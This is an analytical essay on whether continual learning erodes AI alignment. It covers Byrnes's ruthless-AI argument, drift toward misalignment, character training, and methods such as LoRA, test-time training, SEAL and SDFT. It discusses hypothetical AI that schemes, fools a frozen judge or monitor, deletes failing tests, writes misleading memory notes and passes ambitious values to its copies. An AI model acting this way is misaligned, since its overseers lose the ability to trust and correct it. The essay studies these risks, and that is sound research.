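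Almost by definition, no human text covers a field that hasn't been invented. A developer might get round this by training a model to imitate the process of learning, so that it could learn new things as people do. Byrnes's counterexample is a Deep Q network, an early reinforcement-learning system, teaching itself the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. If a transformer learned to predict every move in that history and the developer then froze its weights, Byrnes doesn't believe it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, beyond anything it had seen. The Deep Q network improved by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own.

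A commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as evidence against this, because one of its graphs seemed to show an imitator overtaking its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the imitator had trained on a much longer run of the teacher than the graph displayed, and the commenter conceded the point. Byrnes proposed cutting off the training records before the teacher has finished improving, to see whether the imitator keeps improving. Another commenter reported a very small success on roughly this test, in which a small network imitated 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines and kept learning until step 100. That method mostly keeps counts and averages, so the result shows little more than that a network can copy a simple learning rule.

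Byrnes specifies that the system in his sealed box has no human input. Most deployed systems would have plenty, so the premise is much weaker for them. For example, people review a coding assistant's code, and the text people write next year will cover that year's tools.

Byrnes's argument also depends on the claim that a system can't simply train on its own best thinking. A commenter suggested doing this with long, careful reasoning. Byrnes answered that some mistakes would get through, training would make the model more confident in them, and the next round would build on them. If 99% of new ideas are sound and each depends on the one before, a chain of 100 has a 37% chance of being sound throughout, and a chain of 1,000 has about a 0.004% chance. But this calculation assumes that nobody goes back to correct earlier mistakes. In science, a wrong idea tends to produce contradictions later,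 and a system that detected them could do much better.

Byrnes believes that such closed loops won't work for language models, but he hasn't shown it. When a commenter cited a recent system that made progress in mathematics, he declined to argue further and wrote that time would tell. He pointed out that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. This fits his claim that the updates need a ground truth, although, as he says, human mathematicians made progress without that kind of ground truth.

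### Whether every ground truth rewards ruthlessness

The proof checker Lean is a useful test of the claim that training on ground truth makes a system ruthless. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of how the prover treats people. Training against Lean could reward a system for exploiting a bug in Lean, but it wouldn't reward lying to users, because no users are involved. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips.

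He worries about objectives that involve people, because he thinks strong optimisation turns mild goals into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which forcibly drugging the human would achieve. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, he cites the experience of people who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind post about agents that satisfied their scoring rules in unintended ways.

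Updates don't require an explicit reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, the student is given only the task, and training moves the student towards the teacher's predictions on the student's own attempts. This method still needs an expert. In a field with no experts, something would have to select which attempts to copy, and that selection would again depend on ground truth.

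Another commenter proposed mixing several rewards, including scores from equally capable AI systems that check for deception. The commenter argued that early humans judged one another in a similar way and that most people turned out decent. Byrnes answered with what he calls the strategy-stealing argument. A clever person who cares only about having as many grandchildren as possible can copy anything a loving parent does that helps, and can stop as soon as it no longer helps. The ruthless person therefore does at least as well as the loving parent. Byrnes concluded that selection on behaviour is at best neutral between honesty and scheming, and probably favours scheming.

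Evolution produced people who love their children for their own sake, which is a problem for this argument. Byrnes explains this by saying that evolution had no way to build a direct desire for grandchildren into the brain, and that people aren't good enough at long-term planning to pursue one ruthlessly. The commenter thought that pretending to care is a bad strategy because friends notice. Developers would notice even more, since they can watch everything a system does and look inside it. Byrnes replied that people find pretence emotionally tiring but not intellectually hard, since viewers of a television drama switch easily between talking about a character and talking about the actor.

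I see no flaw in the claim that a perfect schemer could match an honest system's score, but that doesn't mean training would produce one.

Training strengthens the things a model already does that score well. If an honest model gets the maximum reward, a dishonest one can't get more. Scheming has an advantage only where dishonesty would raise the reward and the checks miss it, so much depends on how good the checks are and how often the system encounters their gaps. Byrnes accepts that people are evidence that capable planners can be decent. He thinks there is probably a way to build such systems, but that nobody has found it.

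### Whether a share of the training measures influence

If a system trained every year on as much new data as its whole pretraining had contained, human text would make up 10% of the total after nine years and 1% after 99. The last premise is that human text loses influence as its share shrinks, but its influence also depends on the direction in which the new data changes the model's behaviour.

A toy calculation shows the difference. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a model is honest in some situation, and let each update shift the log-odds of honesty by $\delta$. After $n$ updates,

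$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + n\delta$$

If the model starts out honest 99% of the time and $\delta$ is zero, it is still honest 99% of the time after a million updates, however small the share of human text has become. If $\delta$ is −0.001, honesty falls to 50% after about 4,600 updates and to 1% after about 9,200. The share of human text could be identical in both cases, so the loss of honesty comes from a small, consistent push rather than from literal dilution. In a real network, $\delta$ would rarely be exactly zero, because training on one thing disturbs others.

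Data that a model generates can also carry its existing traits. Qureshi describes an experiment by Owain Evans and others in which a model that preferred owls generated apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and the effect was strongest when both models were built from the same base model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. So a model could pass some of its pretrained behaviour to its successors without any human text in their training data. It could pass on its faults just as easily, and these experiments don't show which traits would survive thousands of rounds of selection for reward.

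Byrnes doesn't equate reinforcement learning's share of training with its influence in current models either. A commenter asked whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent once reinforcement learning dominated their training. He answered that using more computing power than pretraining is very different from making pretraining irrelevant. The commenter agreed that computing power was the wrong measure and suggested using the amount of training signal instead. The topics of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) include post-training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, which fits his view that imitation still supplies most of what models can do.

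He also listed some findings that would confuse him, though not necessarily change his mind. He would definitely be confused by a decent model that had learned from reward alone, with no pretraining. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reward training that its written reasoning was unrecognisable in any language. And he might be confused if decent models regularly produced results to which the pretrained model gave a probability of around $10^{-100}$, even with the cleverest sampling methods.

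### Selection pressure that runs out

A model could also lose its good behaviour without any reward for bad behaviour. In the toy calculation, random side effects could push honesty up after one update and down after the next, and these changes would add up if nothing corrected them. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, explore this possibility. They call a system aligned if it keeps to its developers' specification. They hypothesise that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

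Proponents of this argument compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Random motion spreads the heat out, and a burner can keep the pot warm only until the gas runs out. Developers keep a system aligned by testing it and correcting failures, but each round removes only the misalignment that the test detects. The longer they rely on one test, the less they learn from it. Something similar happens when developers train a language model against a fixed reward model. Eventually the language model finds high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family", so researchers limit the number of training steps.

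Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents. Each agent had its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and was either detectable or undetectable. The simulation replaced detectable agents that became misaligned with aligned ones, whose traits it drew from the current population, and left undetectable ones in place permanently. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Agents that became misaligned quickly tended to be replaced early by steadier ones. Misalignment built up much faster when the starting population had fewer steady agents, and nobody knows which starting population resembles real AI systems.

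In a second toy model, the misalignment detector could change during training. Each correction made the system more aligned but also made the detector a little less accurate, since fooling the detector was another way to avoid the penalty. Alignment eventually collapsed, but it held up when Clymer and colleagues added a separate penalty for fooling the detector. Such a penalty might exist in reality if a model can't fool the detector without damaging abilities it needs.

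They raise a good objection to their own hypothesis. Misalignment that evades every test is also a very specific state, so it isn't clear why random changes would lead there. For the hypothesis to hold, hidden misalignment would have to occupy a far larger region of possible weight settings than alignment does. Training would also have to be able to move the model from one region to the other without reducing its performance, and long training would have to favour larger regions. As far as they know, nobody has tested any of this.

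Their small experiment with real models was inconclusive. They trained Llama-3-70B-instruct on ordinary instruction data that neither rewarded nor discouraged good conduct, then tested it on dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving itself. Its behaviour hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't look like steady drift either. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning still appears mostly benign, although it had no training in honesty or harmlessness. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or describes an effect too slow to matter.

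A commenter under the post argued that when fine-tuning breaks down, the model by default moves back towards its pretrained behaviour. The commenter thought this might produce incoherent bad behaviour but didn't expect it to produce misaligned goals. In the warm pot analogy, room temperature is ordinary pretrained behaviour, not hidden scheming. This is a strong reply for current models, and the DeepSeek example fits it. It wouldn't apply to Byrnes's sealed box, where centuries of updates would leave little pretrained behaviour to return to.

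The same commenter said that developers who reward task completion and get coherent bad behaviour haven't seen drift, because they trained the system on a goal other than alignment and got a system that wasn't aligned. That is a fair description of Byrnes's argument, and it means that suppressing random changes wouldn't answer him, because in his argument the objective itself causes the change. But developers don't choose everything that their objective rewards. For example, a company that rewards a coding assistant for passing tests may get one that deletes the failing tests.

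## The argument that good character can be kept through continued training

Byrnes claims that reward would dilute away the decency a model gets from human text. A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that a developer can keep training the model in good conduct at the same time. For example, if everyday rewards teach a coding assistant to delete failing tests, its developer can continue to train it to behave well. Human text can't cover a field that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can keep producing training data that teaches honesty for as long as the model keeps learning.

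Another commenter, Victor Levoso, had already complained that Byrnes was answering only the weaker optimists. Levoso asked why, if a language model picks up something like people's social instincts by imitating them, those instincts couldn't guide its further learning. Levoso pointed out that people pursue goals too, mostly without becoming ruthless. Levoso was partly arguing the optimists' side, but guessed that developers could probably get language models to make new inventions in Byrnes's sealed box and would probably make the models ruthless by accident, unless they really knew what they were doing or got extremely lucky.

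### Why character might survive

The commenter who proposed continued character training imagines a system like a very good scientist or entrepreneur. It makes and carries out ambitious plans but avoids anything very dangerous, partly on principle and partly because a lot of useful work isn't risky. The commenter accepts that long reinforcement learning or reflection could break this character. Still, they think it is more than 50% likely to survive in roughly human-level systems that get character training before release and more training and prompting afterwards. They are "a bit more nervous" about superintelligence, but think the argument may well hold there. These are one person's impressions, not based on any calculation.

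The first reason for optimism is that character training can keep a fixed share of all updates, however long the learning goes on. The toy calculation used for the dilution argument can be extended to test this. Suppose character training makes up a share $s$ of the updates and each such update raises the log-odds of honesty by $c$, while each of the other updates lowers them by $d$. The average change per update is

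$$\Delta = s\,c - (1-s)\,d$$

With $s$ at 1% and $d$ at 0.001, honesty holds steady or improves as long as $c$ is at least 0.099. So one character-training update in a hundred can be enough indefinitely, if it shifts honesty about a hundred times as much as an ordinary update does. That ratio could be realistic, because character training aims directly at honesty, while most work on something like a sorting function has almost nothing to do with it. But a fixed share guarantees nothing if the character-training updates become weaker.

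Second, people interpret what happens to them through the values they already have. A lawyer who wins a case by hiding a document might feel ashamed and resolve never to do it again. The commenter adds that people often set smaller goals in line with their values, get better at reaching them, and notice when reaching one has harmed something they care about more.

It's less clear how this would work in a language model, because a reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it even if that behaviour conflicts with the model's values. For existing values to moderate the learning, the system's own judgement has to influence which updates happen. The commenter suggests that the system could check its conduct against its existing character, and that the result could be part of the training objective. The system would start out close to Claude's current character and hopefully stay close.

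Self-checking is risky because the model doing the checking changes along with the behaviour it checks. Suppose a model compares itself every month with last month's version and accepts a drop of one percentage point in how often it is honest. It could go from 99% to 87% in a year and pass every check. A written standard would stay fixed, but the model would still have to interpret it, and its interpretation could change.

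### How developers train a character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, in *Open Character Training*, describe the first open implementation of a process that AI companies had used without publishing much about it. *A list of research directions in character training* summarises the steps:

1. The developer writes a constitution, a document describing the character that the model should have.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers requests in that character.
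3. The developer trains the model to prefer the teacher's answers, without showing it the constitution. The model therefore has to absorb the character into its weights.
4. The model answers introspective questions about the constitution, and two copies of it discuss the constitution for ten turns. The developer then trains the model on these transcripts.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without needing a separate reward model. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the standard loss is

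$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from that copy to satisfy the loss. At the start the two policies are identical and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. The training therefore teaches a preference relative to where the model already was, and it takes for granted that the model can already produce both sorts of answer.

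Anthropic's method has changed. Its 2022 constitution was a list of principles for the training procedure to sample from, according to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from one of them. Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training to make its models follow the document, which explains who Claude should be and why.

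### Choosing a character from the pretraining text

Anthropic proposed in 2026 that later training shapes a model's character by selecting among personas the model learned in pretraining, rather than by building a new one from scratch. Pretraining teaches a huge range of personas because predicting human text requires predicting what all sorts of people would write. This would explain how a fairly short document can settle a model's behaviour in situations the document never mentions, since the model has already learned how the kind of person it describes tends to behave.

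One way to picture the selection is as Bayesian updating, in which each training example shifts belief towards whichever persona was more likely to have produced it:

$$P(k \mid D) \propto P(k)\prod_i P(d_i \mid k)$$

Here $k$ is a persona and the $d_i$ are the examples. This is only a simplified picture of training, though a commenter under *A list of research directions in character training* mentions a conjecture that ordinary training approximates Bayesian learning under suitable settings. Suppose a coding assistant is 99% a conscientious engineer and 1% a corner-cutter, and its users reward something that the corner-cutter is twice as likely to do. After seven such examples, the corner-cutter's share is 56%. Seven equally strong examples of conscientious work would bring it back to 1%.

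If this account is right, it supports the optimists, because a good persona that training has pushed aside is still there and can be selected again. It also means that bad personas remain easy to select. But selection only works on what pretraining supplied, and Byrnes is talking about training that continues until it has replaced nearly all of that.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* raises this doubt about models that already exist. Reasoning models outperform GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, with fewer weights, so the post argues that they must be doing something other than simulating a persona. On a naive version of the theory, their character shouldn't have survived being trained to reason. The post concedes that Claude kept a somewhat similar persona as it became smarter and learned to reason. This supports the optimists, and it's better evidence than either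 side offered in the comments. However, Anthropic chose the training tasks and decided when to stop, and continual learning gives up some of that control.

A trained character may also fail to carry over from one kind of output to another. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tests this by having models write emails while working as agents, rather than chat with a user. Emails are free-form prose, so the character should show even when the model is working on a task. A small classifier, taken from Maiya and colleagues, predicts which of 11 personas wrote each email. As the title indicates, the character doesn't always transfer. If character can weaken between chats and emails, developers shouldn't assume it will hold when a model works in a field of science that doesn't exist yet.

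### Byrnes's rejoinder

Byrnes called mixing character training into continual learning an interesting idea, but he concluded that it wouldn't work when the learning is open-ended. He argues that a constitution's effect depends on a link the model learned in pretraining. For example, training on "I will be honest" makes a model more honest because, in human text, honest behaviour follows those words more often than it follows other words.

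He illustrates this with a world in which everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" immediately told a lie. A model pretrained on that world's books and websites would learn that the phrase comes before lying, so training it on a constitution that promised honesty would make it lie, as if the definition of "honest" had been swapped. In the real world the phrase is associated with honesty, but that association is still a fact about human text. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect training on a constitution to work.

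In the toy calculation, Byrnes's claim means that $c$ shrinks as the model drifts. Suppose $c$ starts at 0.15, above the 0.099 needed, and slowly falls to 0.08. Honesty improves for a long time and then begins to decline, and the decline speeds up if it weakens the links further. Several good years would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Byrnes then considers a way around the problem. The developer could freeze one copy of the model while it still understands the constitution, and use it as a judge to score the learner's conduct. The judge's understanding would never drift. Byrnes thinks this fails in one of two ways, depending on how hard the training pushes:

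- Under strong optimisation, the learner finds outputs that fool the judge into approving conduct that it should reject. The judge never learns from being fooled, so the trick keeps working.
- Under weak optimisation, for instance with the usual KL penalty that permits only slight changes, the learner has little chance to exploit the judge. But the rest of its learning carries on, and eventually it has drifted so far that slight corrections can't pull it back.

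He offered the argument tentatively rather than as a proof. He ended the second point with "Or something like that" and complained that the system under discussion was vague and hypothetical.

### How much the exchange settles

The point about words is a good one, but it conflates two things a model might forget: what people mean by "honest", and the link between describing itself as honest and acting honestly. A model that works with people has to keep understanding the word, or it will fail when somebody asks for an honest estimate of how long a job will take, so ordinary use would keep correcting its understanding. But a con artist can understand the word perfectly well and still deceive people. Character training needs the link to behaviour, and nothing in everyday work guarantees that this link survives. In Byrnes's sealed box there would be no users, so the model could lose both.

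A developer could test whether the link is weakening by taking checkpoints from the first, sixth and twelfth months of continual learning, giving each the same small amount of character training, and recording how much its conduct improves on fresh tests. If Byrnes is right, each later checkpoint should improve less than the one before. If they all improved equally, the optimists could reasonably claim that character training keeps up with drift over at least that period. Neither side cites an experiment like this.

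The dilemma about the judge leaves out some options, such as replacing the judge once developers discover that the learner is fooling it. A commenter under *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that continual learning could let an agent and its overseer develop together, so that the agent doesn't get stuck exploiting one fixed bias. That would help with the problem of a judge that never learns, but a judge that keeps learning can also drift, so the developer then needs a way to check it.

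A KL penalty measured from the latest checkpoint would allow the gradual drift that Byrnes fears. A strict enough penalty measured from the original model would limit the total drift, but it would probably also limit how much new science the model can learn.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. The estimate of over 50% is for roughly human-level systems, while Byrnes is sceptical that good behaviour would survive "arbitrary amounts" of open-ended learning. Both could be right, because a character that lasts through ten years of office work might not last through the equivalent of thousands of years in a box. The commenter hasn't shown that character training would work over that much learning, and Byrnes hasn't shown how much learning it would take for the training to fail.

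### Other ways for values to change

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts from June 2026, Subramani, Arike and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that character training will improve and become harder to override. They still see three main ways an agent's values could change after release. All three worry them much more when updates are hard to read and nothing limits how far the agent can move from the checkpoint its developer tested.

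The most direct objection is that nobody chooses deployment tasks with alignment in mind. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct and add ones that teach good conduct, but after release the agent trains on whatever job it is given and gradually becomes the sort of agent that does well at it. The third post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compares this to how work changes people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The post also cites an experiment that already has this problem, in which an agent learns to help a simulated student do homework without leaving obvious signs of AI use. Jobs that last for weeks might push an agent further towards planning around outcomes.

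For this route, the developer could repeat a little character training every day before putting the model back into service. Whether that would be enough depends, as before, on how strong the character training is relative to the job's incentives.

#### Reflection

An agent could also change its values by thinking about them, even if no reward ever favoured bad behaviour. Subramani and colleagues use Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. The result can be good, such as extending concern to animals, or horrifying, such as concluding that the way to eliminate suffering is to kill everyone who might suffer.

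Several things could set this off:

- Goals conflict. An agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and it may settle them by ranking one above the others.
- The developer asks for reflection. Claude's constitution says that Anthropic hopes Claude can reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium" in which it endorses its values after careful thought.
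- The agent meets a situation where people have no clear preferences, so it has to work out what they would endorse.
- Its picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit decided that personal identity amounts to no more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people. An AI that valued conscious welfare and later decided that consciousness doesn't exist might start to value something else, or nothing.

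Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt agents will question their own goals much, since an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so even an agent built purely for ability will get into the habit of questioning goals. They are less sure that the habit would spread to the agent's highest goals.

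In continual learning, an agent that saves its conclusions starts its next session from them. This makes it harder to rely on the agent's existing values to keep its learning on course, because it can find reasons in those values to change them. For example, an agent could start with a sincere wish to reduce suffering and reason its way to the worst version of utilitarianism.

In the same series, Subramani and colleagues propose testing how stable different constitutions are. A researcher would show a model its constitution and ask for changes, give the revised version to a fresh copy, and repeat until a copy declines to change anything. The researcher could then compare the final document with the original. This would be fairly cheap to run on current models, although a model's edits to a document might not reflect how it would behave after months of work.

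#### Shared memory

The third route is for values to spread between copies. Language models already do this indirectly. Subramani and colleagues cite Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", which persuaded users to call them up in many chats, pass on prompts that produce them, and post descriptions of them online. Each step needed a person's help, but no one would be needed if thousands of copies read and wrote to one memory bank or shared weight updates. Several coding agents working from one instruction file are an early, harmless example.

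Some values would spread more easily than others. Alex Mallen, whose argument they adopt, points out that an agent with long-term ambitions for influence has a reason to pass them on to future copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's bug fix does not. So even if ambitious values were rare at first, they could become common without making agents any better at their work. Mallen argues that most values of this kind are dangerous.

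Readable memory helps here, since a reviewer can find the offending note. But if files hold everything an agent has learned, the agent can reproduce itself by copying them into a new session, without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues consider this risk but worry more about shared memory that people can't read.

A commenter thought it strange that the list left out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The person who replied agreed that it deserved a mention but considered it less central, because an agent could also do this during ordinary training. However, continual learning gives an agent more time to find out how its reward works.

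### Expected benefits for alignment

Learning after release could also make problems easier to fix. At present, when a deployed model behaves badly in a situation nobody anticipated, developers often add an instruction to its system prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that they could instead retrain a continually learning agent soon after seeing the failure, and that this might be more robust. The post warns that methods which teach new skills efficiently may not be as good at teaching better conduct. Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the failure, so it does little to correct misconduct that the agent hides.

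Monitors could read an agent's stored memories as well as its actions and written reasoning. If a coding assistant deletes a test, its notes might show whether it has been collecting ways to get past the checks. This works best when the memories are plain text, though some other formats may be partly readable. One commenter thinks that what an agent chooses to remember will be harder to fake than what it tells people. That may be true at first, but an agent that learns people read its notes could start writing them for those readers.

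An agent with a detailed memory could also explain its actions better. Some developers train models to confess to misconduct, but by the time somebody asks about an action, the system may have removed the reasoning behind it from the model's context. A lasting record would solve this, assuming the agent is honest about what the record contains.

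## Methods for updating weights quickly, and what they gain

Byrnes and his critics are mostly arguing about a learning process that nobody has built, but researchers do have several ways to put new information into a model's weights within seconds or hours, and they have measured what the model gains and loses. The obvious way is supervised fine-tuning of all the weights on examples of good answers. This usually works on the new task but often makes the model much worse at other things. Newer methods try to limit that loss by changing fewer weights, training on different text, or discarding the change once the task is over.

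### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The data and the loss can be the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

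The saving comes from a small $r$. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights, in which a typical matrix is 2,048 by 8,192, or 16,777,216 weights. With $r$ at 8, $B$ has 16,384 weights and $A$ has 65,536, so the adapter has 81,920, about 0.5% as many as the matrix. With $r$ at 128, it would have 7.8% as many.

The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. The adapter reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and each number scales a fixed vector that is added to the layer's output. This limits how varied the change can be but not how strong it is, so an adapter with very few weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot.

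The change lasts as long as the adapter stays attached. Detaching it restores the original model exactly, which makes LoRA much easier to undo than training that overwrites weights. A developer can also merge the adapter into the weights and start a new one for the next update. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares this with continuing to train a single adapter. The total change to a matrix never exceeds rank $r$ with a single adapter, but it can reach rank $tr$ after $t$ updates if the developer merges a new adapter each time. A matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 can't have a rank above 2,048, so after 256 merged adapters of rank 8, the rank limit may no longer restrict the total change. At one update every five hours, that would take 53 days.

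The paper also splits the drift inside a network into two parts. Let $K$ be what a layer received before the update, $E$ the change in what it receives now, and $F$ and $F'$ the layer's calculation before and after. The change in what it passes on is

$$\big[F'(K)-F(K)\big] + \big[F'(K+E)-F'(K)\big]$$

The first bracketed term is the drift that the layer's own new weights create, and the second is the drift that it passes on from earlier layers. LoRA creates new drift in every layer that has an adapter, and often every layer has one.

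### Training on the task at hand

In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on the very text or puzzle it is working on. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a deliberately silly model, a transformer with its attention removed. Attention is the part that looks back at earlier text, so this model only sees the latest token. It can still build up a memory if it trains on the text while reading:

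$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the ordinary next-token loss at position $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. If "Okafor" keeps following "Captain" in a novel, the model learns through these weight updates to predict "Okafor" after "Captain", even though it can't access the earlier text.

Real models have attention, which leaves less for the gradient steps to add. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Krause and colleagues adapted every weight of a Transformer-XL model as it processed Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity fell from 18.3 to 16.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so this modest improvement made the correct token about 12% more probable on average.

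Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, built a version for already released models. It updates a small set of fast-changing weights, using the model's own internal representation of the next token as the target for each update. On RULER, a benchmark of tasks over long texts, it raised scores by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 for Mistral-7B, 4.1 for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for Qwen3-0.6B. The models also had the text in their context, so these gains are in addition to what context provides.

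*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* cites proofs that one common form of test-time training is mathematically a kind of attention. If temporarily changing the weights and attending to the context can be the same calculation, then the dispute about whether learning has to happen in the weights is partly about terminology, at least for changes that last a few minutes.

Test-time training can also work from a handful of solved examples, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) shows. In an ARC puzzle, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The method makes extra training data by rotating and flipping the example grids, trains a LoRA adapter on that data, and uses the adapted model to answer.

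Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compared test-time training with showing the examples in context. They used eight puzzles that they had picked for being solvable with test-time training. Llama-3.2-1B solved none of them from context and all eight after test-time training with hand-chosen settings. Because the researchers picked the puzzles this way, the comparison shows only that a few gradient steps can let a very small model solve some puzzles it can't solve from context, not how common such puzzles are.

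Test-time training normally discards its weight updates after each task, so the model starts the next one from the checkpoint its developer tested. It becomes continual learning only if the updates carry over to later tasks.

### Models that write their own training data

Training a model directly on a short text teaches it little. Zweiger and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions, and then asked it questions about each passage without showing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly, up from 32.7% before the training.

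Their method, SEAL, trains the model to rewrite the passage into better training data:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications. The researchers call this a self-edit.
2. A copy of the model trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, using the ordinary next-token loss.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from memory, and its score is the reward for the list.
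4. The system tries five lists for each of 50 passages and keeps the best list for each. The original model then trains on those 50, so that it learns to write lists of that kind.

After two rounds of this, the scores in per cent were:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages in one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
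| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that their 7-billion-weight model wrote better training data than GPT-4.1. For single passages, the difference is about seven questions out of 974, which could easily be noise, but the difference for 200 passages is more convincing.

In the paper's appendix, the untrained model scored 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications. Changing one sentence of the prompt therefore helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the better prompt raised the score to 55.6%, but much of the benefit evidently comes from seeing the same facts in many different wordings.

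The researchers chose SQuAD because the model can understand these passages when they are in its context. It therefore answers much better with the passage in context than from memory, even after SEAL has updated its weights. SEAL also requires a lot of compute. Each round involved 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two high-end chips.

On the ARC puzzles, the self-edit specifies which rotations and flips to use, how fast to train and for how long. The untrained model's choices led to the right answer 20% of the time. SEAL raised this to 72.5%, or 29 out of 40 attempts, but fixed settings that people had chosen got 100%.

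In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that in practice the model only supplies data and settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest. The term "self-adapting" therefore slightly overstates the model's role, since people design the training procedure and choose the tests used to evaluate the model.

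### Teaching itself from a demonstration

SEAL needs questions with known answers. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, needs expert demonstrations instead. It uses one model as both teacher and student.

Suppose the task is to turn a user's request into the right call to a weather service. The student sees only the request and writes an answer. The teacher, which also sees an expert's answer, reads through what the student wrote and gives its own probabilities at each token. If the student wrote the wrong function name, the teacher will have given that name a low probability, and training moves the student towards the teacher there. In the basic form, the loss is the KL divergence

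$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

for a request $x$ and a demonstration $c$. (The researchers found that the opposite order of the two distributions worked better in practice.) All of the weights train, and the change is permanent.

Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student to copy the expert's answer word for word, in a style that may differ from its own. SDFT trains on-policy, and the teacher's outputs remain similar to the original model's. On the tool-calling task, the teacher was 0.68 nats away from the original model, while a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers was 1.26 nats away. The teacher also solved every problem, while the model without demonstrations solved 42%, but this isn't surprising because the demonstration contains the right answer. More reassuringly, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations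 and found sound reasoning in all of them.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on each of three tasks separately, then tested on six older benchmarks of general ability. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the new task, then average accuracy on the six older benchmarks, in per cent.

| New task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
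| Tool calls | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
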